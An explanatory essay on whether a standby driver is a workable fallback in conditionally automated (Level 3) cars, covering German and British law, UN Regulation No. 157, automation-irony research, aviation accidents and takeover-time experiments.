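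The bill drew early objections. vzbv's *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), a submission by the federation of German consumer organisations, criticised it for defining neither a timely takeover request nor "intended use". The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments that had to apply the law, complained in an opinion printed by the Deutscher Bundestag that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver.

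A recent amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act replaces "highly or fully automated" driving with "automated driving". The government explained in its bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, that the old terms no longer matched international usage. Parliament passed the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), and the state governments consented on 8 May, according to the Bundesrat's document of the same title (2026). Denner (2026), in *Points trading banned*, gave 1 July as the date the amendment would take effect.

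### Who answers for a late takeover

Suppose the car with the paperback reader hits a vehicle at the roadworks. The injured party can claim directly from the car's liability insurer. The keeper, usually the owner, is strictly liable for damage caused by operating the car, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that a technical defect does not normally release the keeper from that liability. The injured party can therefore be compensated before anyone establishes whether the driver or the software was to blame.

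The driver's own liability depends on fault, which the law presumes unless she proves that she took the necessary care. She will struggle to prove this if she kept reading after the takeover request sounded. If the system drove into the obstacle without requesting a takeover, and there was no other obvious warning, she was doing what section 1b allows. The Act also requires the car to store its position, when the system was in use and any takeover requests, so that a court can distinguish a late takeover from a malfunction.

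The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets the Act's requirements, and is liable under product liability and general tort law if a defective system causes harm. How insurers and manufacturers split the costs is less settled. The parliamentary researchers say that settling this split and fitting the liability rules to European AI law are the largest remaining challenges in those rules.

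All this makes the standby driver workable as a legal arrangement, because victims get paid and everyone has a defined duty. That would be true even if drivers proved to be bad at taking over.

Japan reached a similar arrangement by amending its vehicle and traffic laws together, with effect from April 2020, to allow Level 3 cars on public roads. The technical specifications largely matched those that the UN forum adopted two months later. The traffic law also covered data storage and checks that people use the system as intended. Germany had legislated three years before Japan, but by April 2021 its government knew of no carmaker that had applied for approval there. By then Japan had approved a Honda with a traffic-jam system, which the company planned to launch in March 2021.

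### Where the argument leans most

The argument depends most on the car detecting its limits in time, because the other premises rely on this. The system can keep driving during a handover only if it can still handle the situation, and it can give a generous warning only if it detects the problem early. A driver's slow response matters little if the car has detected roadworks from far off. But if the car misreads the road and doesn't detect the error, it neither alerts the driver nor begins to stop. Quick reactions are then no help, because she is looking at her book, as the law allows. Her duty to react to obvious circumstances fills part of this gap. It covers a burst tyre, but a misread lane marking may not be obvious until the car has left its lane.

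The premise would fail if, in ordinary use, drivers regularly faced situations beyond the system's ability with no takeover request, or with one that came too late for slower drivers, and the car's own braking did not make up the difference. In the comparison above, missed limits would raise *s* and late requests would raise *p*. Either could cancel the safety gained on uneventful kilometres. An experiment in which the request always sounds on cue cannot detect missed limits, so evidence about them has to come from cars on public roads.

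## The case that a driver on standby is not a real fallback

A car that detects its limits early can still hand over to a driver who is in no state to drive well. Critics of conditional automation argue that standing by puts drivers in that state, and that the problem grows as the car improves. Their argument predates automated cars and comes from research on process plants and cockpits, where people were already waiting for rare failures in the early 1980s.

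### Bainbridge's control rooms

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about plants where machines run the process and operators take over when something abnormal happens. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators also lose the easy work that kept them in practice.

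Bainbridge illustrated the loss of skill with the job of moving a process to a new level by hand. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around its target. Manual skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may handle it like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time such an operator takes over, so the job demands more skill than normal. The operator will also struggle to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

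Operators on standby also lack knowledge of the current situation. Someone controlling a process remembers their predictions and plans for it more than the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately has only minimal information to go on.

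A motorist has an easier job than a control-room operator. She can see most of what she needs through the windscreen, and the traffic of half an hour ago no longer matters, so we can't use the control-room figure to estimate how long she needs. But the same mechanism applies to her. A driver looking up from a paperback doesn't know that the lorry ahead keeps braking or that a motorcycle has just moved into her blind spot, as she would if she had been steering.

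### An experiment on losing track

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automation affects situation awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored specialist knowledge, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while the program was working was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

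Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely explanation was that people had shifted from active to passive processing, but they did not isolate this as the cause. Someone who chooses a route has to work through the information, whereas someone who watches a program choose only receives the result. The researchers also measured how quickly people made decisions, but a driver has to carry out the decision at speed.

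If a driver on standby is not a real fallback, the obvious remedy is to leave people part of the task. Conditional automation cannot do this without giving up its main attraction, that the driver may do something else. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a study of this remedy with thirty people in a simulated control task that included automation failures. The evidence for the remedy is uneven. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, few studies had systematically examined how the degree of automation affects people, and their results were "somewhat mixed".

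### From the control room to the car

Endsley later generalised the problem as the "automation conundrum". *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) argues that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over. *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* lists passive processing, misplaced trust and changes in the feedback people get among the causes.

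*The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) applied this concern to cars. Manufacturers were already selling partly automated vehicles, but fully autonomous ones still seemed some way off. The paper therefore focused on the long period in between, when a car does much of the driving but still needs a person.

According to this argument, the driver becomes a less reliable fallback as a conditionally automated car becomes more reliable. As engineers improve the system, it handles more situations by itself and the driver has to take over less often. The driver then gets less practice, pays less attention to the traffic and stops expecting to be needed. The remaining takeovers happen in situations that the engineers could not solve, which are likely to be difficult.

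Handovers may not become rare. A carmaker can use a better system to offer automated driving at higher speeds or in rain, which creates new reasons to call the driver. The German government expected takeover requests at Level 3 to be frequent. Even with a near-perfect system, a commuter will take over every evening when she leaves the motorway. Those handovers keep her used to taking the wheel but give her little practice at making sense of unexpected roadworks. The argument is therefore strongest for unplanned handovers, which can become rare while planned ones remain routine.

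The claim that people lose skill rests mainly on evidence from process control and aviation. It applies only partly to motorists, because someone with a Level 3 car still drives by hand wherever the system does not work. The claim that people lose situation awareness applies better, because a person absorbed in a book cannot follow the traffic closely.

Researchers have much more trouble reproducing the rarity of takeover requests in a laboratory. *The Effects of Driving with Different Levels of Unreliable Automation* (De Winter et al., 2016) reports two driving-simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, that compared four levels of automation from manual to highly automated driving. An event requiring intervention occurred about every three minutes. That schedule is useful for comparing levels of automation, but participants who intervene that often have every reason to expect the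 next event, so they cannot stand in for a driver who has heard no unplanned request for three months.

### Would rarer handovers make the car more dangerous?

Even if greater reliability makes drivers worse at taking over, the car may still become safer. Suppose engineers reduce handovers from one every 50 kilometres to one every 500. Total crashes from handovers would then rise only if each handover became more than ten times as risky.

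Part of any rise in the average risk of a handover would also have nothing to do with the driver. If nine out of ten handovers carry no risk and engineers eliminate exactly those nine, the average risk rises tenfold, although the driver is as capable as before and the number of crashes has not changed. To show that rarer handovers make the car more dangerous, critics would have to show that drivers get worse at taking over, by enough to outweigh the reduction in handovers.

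That calculation shows that better automation need not make roads more dangerous, but it does not show that the driver is a reliable fallback. A designer who relies on the driver in hard cases needs to know how well the driver handles them, and a good average over all journeys cannot show that.

### When the alarm works and the handover fails

The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, received a clear warning and had minutes to respond (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). Ice blocked the airspeed sensors that the autopilot needs, so the aircraft sounded an alarm and passed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover from the stall, the pilots needed to point the nose down. More than a minute later they were still above 30,000 feet, high enough to recover,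 but they never did. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they control. Elish notes the suggestion that lost skill was a main reason the crew failed to recover. The stall warning was also misleading. The wings reached such an extreme angle to the airflow that the computer rejected the reading and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to trigger it.

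The crash shows that an alarm and several minutes do not guarantee a successful handover, even to professionals, but one crash cannot show how often handovers fail. Elish acknowledges that highly automated systems have made air travel much safer overall. Recovering from a stall also takes specialised knowledge that braking does not, which weakens the case against relying on a standby driver. However, a pilot at cruising height has far longer to think than a driver approaching traffic cones, which strengthens that case.

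Some accidents cited in this debate did not involve a handover. In a slide presentation on aviation, Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Confusion about the autopilot's setting is a danger of automation, but the crash is weak evidence about how well people take over on request.

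### What the takeover request changes

Defenders of Level 3 can rightly answer part of the objection by pointing out that a Level 3 driver does not have to catch errors unprompted. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She concludes that the monitoring has to be done by an automatic alarm. A takeover request is such an alarm. The vigilance problem is therefore a strong objection to Level 2, where the driver supervises throughout, but a much weaker one to Level 3.

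Endsley's aviation slides divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding what state it is in. A timely takeover request deals with detection but does much less to help the driver understand the system's state.

Bainbridge also asked who notices when the alarm itself is not working. If a Level 3 car misreads the road without detecting its error, it will not warn the driver, who is allowed to look away and may miss the error too. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tyre loses air slowly, for instance, the system could keep the car straight by steering gently against the pull, and the driver would feel nothing through the wheel until she took over. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

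She favoured automatic shutdown where shutting a process down is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She accepted manual shutdown where the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

UN Regulation No. 157 follows much of this advice. The car must handle sudden emergencies itself and stop if nobody takes over. But it normally waits ten seconds before it begins to stop, which is closer to Bainbridge's "few seconds" than to her several minutes. For failures that develop at intermediate speed, she suggested that operators gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. This requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator, and car owners get no such training. Casner and Hutchins have since called for minimum training standards for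 drivers of partially automated cars, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *New Paper Explores Why We Should Train Drivers* (2019).

Regular drivers have practised braking and steering for years, which should help them keep the car in its lane. It helps less with decisions such as whether to stop before the cones or move into a gap, which depend on traffic they have only just started watching. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training people for it.

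### The moral crumple zone

When a handover fails, the person who was supposed to take over is easy to blame. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes someone who absorbs the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest human operator.

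One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They made the accident worse, but they were acting on the information that the plant's designers had given them.

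Elish's account of aircraft certification is the closest parallel to conditional automation. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control, so when the handover fails, only the pilot is left to blame. A Level 3 car could create the same situation. Suppose it requests a takeover and keeps driving as required, but the driver grabs the wheel after three seconds and hits the barrier. The mandatory recorder would show that she ended automated control by steering, but would not have to show that she was still working out where the cones began.

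Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. A Level 3 driver is harder to blame for looking away, because she is allowed to read until the car issues a takeover request, whereas the Uber driver's job was to watch the car continuously.

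Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered none. The technicians could not have known, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer's software. A Level 3 car that drives into an obstacle without requesting a takeover resembles the Therac-25. A driver who responds to a request and then makes a mistake is more like the Air France pilots, and is more exposed to blame.

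Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A court may assign blame more fairly than a newspaper, especially where the law gives duties to the keeper and manufacturer as well as the driver. But compensation after a crash does not make the handover safer, and a finding of driver error can distract from the design that made the error likely.

### Who acted on these doubts

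The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, has raised related concerns about new UN rules for Level 2, which would let a car overtake on a motorway without confirmation from a driver whose hands are off the wheel. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), its automation specialist Frank Mütze calls it a "recipe for disaster" to have someone monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. Level 3 drivers are not required to do either. ETSC also objects that eye-tracking cannot establish whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Regulation No. 157 has the same weakness, because it accepts gaze at the road as evidence of attentiveness when a driver takes hold of the wheel.

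Google's self-driving car programme, now Waymo, gave up on the standby driver before it had a product to sell. Elish, citing a 2016 New York Times report, writes that the programme changed direction after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem". She uses the term for having the car do all the driving except in the most unexpected or difficult situations, which is close to what Level 3 offers.

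Other companies have skipped Level 3 to work on Level 4 cars or robotaxis, according to the trade publication Fleetpoint, which does not name them. Fleetpoint describes the difficulty of keeping a car under control for several seconds in uncertain conditions while the driver responds. But it also puts the cost of developing a Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double that of Level 2, and notes that liability may shift to the manufacturer. A company could skip Level 3 for those reasons even if it thought drivers would take over well. Google's decision is better evidence of doubt about the driver, although it came before the safeguards in UN Regulation No. 157.

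## The case that the car has to be its own fallback

Google had doubts about the standby driver, so it removed the role from its design. Another approach keeps the driver but does not rely on her for safety. On this view, a conditionally automated car is safe only if it would still be safe when nobody responds to a takeover request. The driver is there for convenience, to steer past traffic cones and finish the journey where the automation alone would have stopped. If she is slow to respond, the trip takes longer.

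### "All situations including failures"

The strongest support for this position is the wording of UN Regulation No. 157. According to its introduction, the active system drives instead of the driver, which means it is to "manage all situations including failures". The first general requirement repeats this phrase and forbids the system from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Neither passage makes an exception for the seconds after a takeover request.

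A system can manage a situation and still crash, and the Regulation sets some limits on which collisions it must avoid. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid hitting it if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is longer than *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a car at 130 km/h and another cutting in at 90 km/h, the threshold is 1.3 seconds, or a gap of 14 metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, a collision may be unavoidable. The requirement to avoid hitting a pedestrian crossing the road applies only up to 60 km/h; above that, the system must reduce the likelihood of a collision.

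Outside these limits, the Regulation allows for the possibility that the car will not fully meet its requirements, but still forbids the system to switch itself off. A carmaker therefore cannot design a system that shuts off in the last second before a crash and leaves the driver to deal with it.

### The distances

Calculations for an unanswered takeover request support the same conclusion. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed until ten seconds after the request, the earliest point at which the minimum risk manoeuvre may normally begin, and then brakes at the full 4 m/s².

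| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 16.7 | 36.1 |
| Distance covered in 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance and time to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m, 4 s | 163 m, 9 s |
| Minimum forward sensor range | 46 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover that range | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |

At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds for the driver to take over and then brakes to a stop needs more than 500 metres, but the rules require it to detect objects only 150 metres ahead. If its first sign of trouble is a stationary lorry at the edge of that range, the car would be more than 200 metres past the lorry's position when the ten seconds ended. Even braking immediately would not be enough, because stopping at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres.

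The Regulation bases its minimum ranges on harder braking, at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres of the minimum range. The car covers those 20 metres in about half a second, and in that time the system has to recognise the obstacle and begin to brake. At 60 km/h, the system has about one second.

If the car only alerted the driver and she braked at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, she would need 82 metres to stop from 130 km/h. That would leave her 1.9 seconds to hear the signal, look up from her paperback, recognise the lorry and press the brake. No sensible design could rely on her doing all that in time, so the car has to brake itself for a sudden obstacle.

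Better sensors add only a few seconds. A range of 300 metres, twice the minimum, gives 8.3 seconds at 130 km/h. The rules allow the car to gain time by slowing down while it waits for the driver, but then it is already acting as its own fallback. In bad weather it has to slow down anyway, because the Regulation requires the system to match its top speed to its current sensor range and braking ability. The Regulation's table allows no more than 80 km/h with a range of 60 metres, and less on a slippery road.

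The driver can therefore be the fallback only for limits that the car has information about well before its sensors reach them. Besides motorway exits, these could include roadworks or a storm, if the car receives outside reports of them. Supporters of the standby driver would accept most of this. The disagreement is about what happens when a limit is foreseen and the driver has time to respond but doesn't.

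### The British user-in-charge

British law is based on a closely related idea from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that advise on law reform. The report recommended that a system should count as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or its driving. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who may have to respond to a takeover request but not to anything else on the road.

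That last condition goes further than SAE International's Level 3, under which the driver should react to a burst tyre without being prompted. The Law Commissions thought this expected too much. They pointed out that even fully engaged drivers often fail to cope with a blow-out, and 612 people died in such incidents in the United States in 2019. Drivers tend to panic and brake hard, which makes matters worse, and someone who has just looked up from something else is more likely to do so.

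The Commissions had similar objections to the German rule on "obvious circumstances" and to a French law that makes the user respond to police officers and emergency vehicles. A driver who is deaf, or who has loud music on, may not hear a siren. The Commissions feared that such rules would reflect what the automation cannot do rather than what a distracted person can notice, and that they could be used to blame users for the system's failures, the danger Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

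A car that asks its user to take over can still qualify as self-driving if it meets three conditions. The request must be clear and reach more than one sense, including touch. It must leave the user enough time to gain situation awareness, though the Law Commissions declined to set a number of seconds. And the car must reduce the risk sufficiently if the user fails to take over.

They wanted "two lines of defence" against that failure. First, the user becomes legally responsible as the driver when the time allowed for the handover ends, even if she has not touched the controls. Second, the car must at least come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

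The threat of prosecution may persuade a driver to put her phone away when the signal sounds, but it has no effect on one who has had a stroke, and then only the car can brake. The Law Commissions discuss incapacitated drivers at length because English criminal law handles their cases badly. A diabetic driver who loses control after taking insulin without eating can plead automatism and be acquitted, but one who loses control because he forgot his insulin has to plead insanity. The Commissions considered this a fault in the law on all driving offences and left it to a separate reform.

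### Immunity and its end

Parliament adopted the scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) summarises the Act's central test as whether a vehicle can travel "autonomously", and do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. The result may vary with place and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways and fail in towns.

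Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven while the system is driving. This protection covers signals and lights but not her own condition or qualifications. It ends when the transition period after a valid takeover request runs out.

Suppose the paperback reader takes the wheel in time, but the car has already put her in a position no careful driver could escape. The Law Commissions give the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes over. They first proposed to excuse the user only if a competent and careful driver "could not have" avoided the offence. Respondents objected that someone who looks up to find a crash imminent may do her best and still drive worse than a person who had been watching the road. The Law Commissions agreed and changed the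 test to the standard of driving one could reasonably expect in the circumstances. Under a similar rule in the Act, when an offence results from something the car did while it was driving, the user is liable only if her own later driving also fell short of that standard and contributed to the offence.

Failing to respond to the request is not an offence in itself under the Law Commissions' scheme, so her liability depends on what the car does next. If it parks itself safely and legally at the roadside, she faces no penalty, but if it stops in a motorway lane, she may have committed the offence of stopping there unnecessarily, and possibly careless or dangerous driving. Two people who sleep through the same signal could therefore face very different penalties because one bought a more capable car. The Commissions chose this deliberately, expecting a missed request to matter less as cars improve.

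Their scheme is therefore a compromise. The car must drive safely without supervision and must stop if nobody responds, but they also write that "safety requires users-in-charge to respond to transition demands". Anyone who thinks the driver is merely a convenience has to reject that claim or wait for cars that are safe even when the driver doesn't respond.

### An empty list

Britain has not yet tried any of this on ordinary drivers. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, an article by a law firm, expects the Act to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027. Much of the detail on handovers is still missing. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on takeover requests. One idea it raised was a minimum interval, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. A further consultation,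 on the safety principles that self-driving cars must meet, closed on 9 September 2026. *Automated Vehicles: Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* excludes the safety of handing control back to the user and assigns it to the wider framework.

The older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 provides for an official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves and makes insurers directly liable for them. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, explains that cars approved under Regulation No. 157 should qualify if their operating conditions include the United Kingdom. The agency still reviews each model for evidence that it can follow British traffic rules and that the carmaker has validated it sufficiently in Great Britain. The list was empty on 19 June 2026, according to the lawyers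 Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). Britain therefore has no record of how often users ignore a takeover request or what happens to the cars that then stop.

### Stopping in a live lane

This position depends on the stop being safe enough, and a car stopped on a motorway is a danger. A substantial minority of those who responded to the Law Commissions wanted only cars that could get out of the traffic before stopping to be called "self-driving".

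The Law Commissions refused to make this a fixed rule. Some British motorways have no permanent hard shoulder, so the rule would hold the car to a higher standard than a human driver who breaks down there. It might also delay useful systems for years, and a system that has just failed may not handle the consequences well. The Commissions accepted that a few stops would be illegal or increase the risk to other road users, and left regulators to judge how much risk is tolerable.

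These arguments about what is practicable lack the figure that would settle the matter, which is how often a car stopped in a live lane gets hit. Crash statistics for broken-down vehicles are the nearest substitute, but they are a poor guide to automated stops. The driver of a failing car usually has some warning and can try to coast to the side, while an automated car in working order may stop in lane with its driver asleep. That driver may also wake up and drive away within seconds, whereas a broken-down car stays until somebody tows it. Calculating the risk also requires a count of the stops that ended harmlessly, most of which do not appear in police records.

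Stopping the car can transfer the risk from its occupants to the people behind them. A driver approaching the stopped car at 130 km/h needs 130 metres to stop if she brakes at 5 m/s², plus 36 metres for every second before she brakes. On a clear, straight road she will see the hazard lights from much further away, but she may not if the car is just over a crest, in fog, or hidden by a van that swerves aside at the last moment. The stopped car is then the kind of sudden obstacle that no standby driver can deal with, and if she too is reading while her car drives, her life depends on her car's sensors.

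Road infrastructure can reduce this risk. The Commissions note that existing British infrastructure detects stopped vehicles, closes lanes and warns other drivers, and they suggest that a car could in future help to trigger an immediate closure. Such a system helps only after it has detected the stop and drivers have seen the signs. Because the risk depends partly on the infrastructure, a stop that is acceptable on one motorway may not be acceptable on another.

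### Reaching the hard shoulder

A car that can change lanes before it stops removes part of the problem, which is why the Regulation requires this ability above 60 km/h. The car has to choose the stopping place that most reduces the risk in the circumstances. The options in the Regulation include the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking, which leaves it partly exposed to passing traffic.

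To reach any of these places, the car needs a gap in traffic, which must be larger the slower the car is moving. Where traffic law has no more specific rule, the car should aim not to make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s². When it moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder, it must also leave at least the distance the car itself travels in half a second. For example, a vehicle may be approaching at 110 km/h in the next lane, with a driver who begins to brake 0.4 seconds after the car starts to cross the line. The car then needs a gap of about 40 metres if it starts to cross at 60 km/h, and about 80 metres if it starts at 30 km/h.

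A car that brakes before looking for a gap therefore makes it harder to change lanes. The Regulation partly addresses this by having the car adjust its speed to the lane it is about to enter. In dense traffic, a car two or three lanes from the edge may still end up stopping in its original lane. Lane changes make stops in live lanes rarer but do not eliminate them, and on a road with no hard shoulder, a live lane may still be the best place available.

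### When the automation itself breaks

All of this assumes that the car can still steer, brake and sense its surroundings. It may not be able to after a severe failure, so the promise to manage "all situations including failures" is weakest in those cases.

The Regulation distinguishes two kinds of severe failure, and a driver can help much more with one than the other. A severe *vehicle* failure, such as a loss of brakes or power, would also impair manual driving. The driver takes over the same impaired car and has less time to understand what is wrong with it. A severe failure of the *automated system*, for instance in an electronic control unit, can leave the steering and brakes working but nothing competent to operate them. A driver who can see the road is then very useful, but this failure may also come without warning, so she may have the least time to take over when she is most needed.

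Engineers can make this case rarer, but not eliminate it, by duplicating power supplies, computers and sensors so that one set can stop the car after the other has failed. The Law Commissions point out that under SAE International's definitions even a Level 4 car, which has no standby driver, may have to fall back on a simple controlled stop after a rare catastrophe such as the loss of its backup power. The Regulation likewise uses the term "severe" only for system failures of very low probability. Supporters of this position consider a remaining risk of that size tolerable, as they do the risk of brake failure in an ordinary car. Each model's safety case has to establish whether the risk is that low. A standby driver who might not look up in time is a poor reason to accept less duplication.

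### Why keep a driver at all?

If the car's own stop is safe enough, it seems odd to require a person who is awake, belted and ready to drive. The Law Commissions even recommended making it an offence for a user-in-charge to sleep, use a handheld phone or watch a screen that doesn't switch off when the takeover request sounds.

One reply is that automatic stops are tolerable only because they are rare, which depends on drivers usually responding. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 cars each drive themselves for 10,000 kilometres a year and request a handover every 50 kilometres. They would issue 20 million requests a year. If drivers missed one request in a hundred, there would be 200,000 automatic stops a year, compared with 20 million if nobody ever responded. A risk per stop that a regulator could accept at 200,000 stops might be intolerable at 20 million.

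Another argument for keeping a standby driver is that somebody has to get the car moving again after it has stopped, and someone already in the seat can do that at once. A car without a standby driver still needs human judgement. The Commissions wanted every vehicle without a user-in-charge to have a licensed operator overseeing its journey, whose staff might guide it round unexpected roadworks or look through its cameras to identify an object in its path. They give the example of an empty bag, which the car can safely drive over, but add that a remote assistant could wrongly make the same decision about a bag full of concrete. A standby driver does this work from a better viewpoint and doesn't depend on a data link.

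Another, weaker reply is that the user-in-charge remains legally responsible for insurance, roadworthiness, the load and children's seat belts. Those duties require a responsible adult in the car, but they don't require her to be awake while the car is driving at 130 km/h.

The reply about rarity does the most damage to the pure form of the position, because it makes the rate at which drivers respond part of the safety case. A carmaker can rely on most drivers to respond to most requests and still design the car so that no single response is needed to prevent a crash. Such a design requires evidence of how likely users are to fail to take over, and the Commissions say the company behind the system should disclose this in its safety case. They also expected the ban on sleeping to become unnecessary as systems improve. That would be reasonable once a car could stop somewhere harmless nearly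 every time, but a car that still stops in the middle lane has to be able to wake its driver.

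## How long drivers need and how long they are given

Across 129 experiments, drivers took back control an average of 2.7 seconds after the signal. UN Regulation No. 157 normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The average doesn't show that drivers have time to spare, because many participants were only seconds from a staged crash, which hurried them. It also hides the slowest drivers, whom the ten-second wait has to accommodate.

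### Five seconds against seven

Much of the later research builds on an experiment reported in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). In a moving simulator at BMW, 32 of the company's employees travelled along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visual task on a screen, which half of them held in their hands. The researchers told them that the automated system was flawless and would alert them if they needed to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and a tone sounded. Half of the participants had five seconds before they would reach the crashed vehicles, and the other half had seven.

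The researchers analysed 28 participants and excluded four others because the scene had already caught their attention. In Liang and colleagues' table, drivers given five seconds of warning made their first deliberate input after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds did so after 2.9. Drivers with the longer warning therefore took 0.8 seconds more to decide and had 1.2 seconds more to act.

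Drivers' braking times also varied more with the longer budget. With five seconds, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual times vary around the average) of 0.34 seconds. With seven seconds, the average rose to 3.10 seconds and the standard deviation almost doubled, to 0.66 seconds.

A comparison group drove the same route by hand and heard no tone. In the five-second version, they reacted after 1.2 seconds, almost a second sooner than the drivers who had been busy with the screen. The 1.2-second figure comes from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth person who had moved before the crash was visible.

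Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers given less time to take over decide faster but generally drive worse afterwards. They also concluded that even seven seconds did not fully compensate for not having followed the traffic beforehand. Their participants were 28 years old on average, and none was over 57.

### Handovers without a hazard

Some takeovers are not urgent, such as when a driver resumes control before a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers with 26 drivers, who either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car asked them to drive. They took substantially longer to take over than drivers in earlier published studies, most of which had used urgent situations. The newspaper readers were slower than those who monitored the system, and their times varied more.

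*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, puts the difference between takeovers with and without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds at the median, depending on how engaged drivers were in their task. Adding this to the two or three seconds typical of urgent experiments suggests that a takeover without time pressure typically takes roughly four to six and a half seconds.

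That would still fit within ten seconds. Eriksson and Stanton were more concerned about the spread of takeover times. In its announcement *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), their university, the University of Southampton, urged designers to look at the range of times as well as the average. A car that waits just long enough for the average driver would not give many of the others enough time.

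### What makes drivers faster or slower

The figure of 2.7 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its data are 520 averages, each for one group of people under one set of conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues describe these as 520 takeover cases, but they are group averages, and individual drivers vary much more. A designer therefore cannot use the standard deviation of the averages, 1.45 seconds, to estimate how many drivers will be late.

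Zhang and colleagues analysed these averages in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. Little else differs between such groups, so the comparison can reveal cause and effect, but few studies are available for some pairs. Second, they looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses far more data but can mislead. For example, universities often test students in simple simulators, while companies test middle-aged drivers in elaborate ones, so an apparent effect of age may come from the equipment. Third, they fitted a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect with the others held constant and allows for differences between studies.

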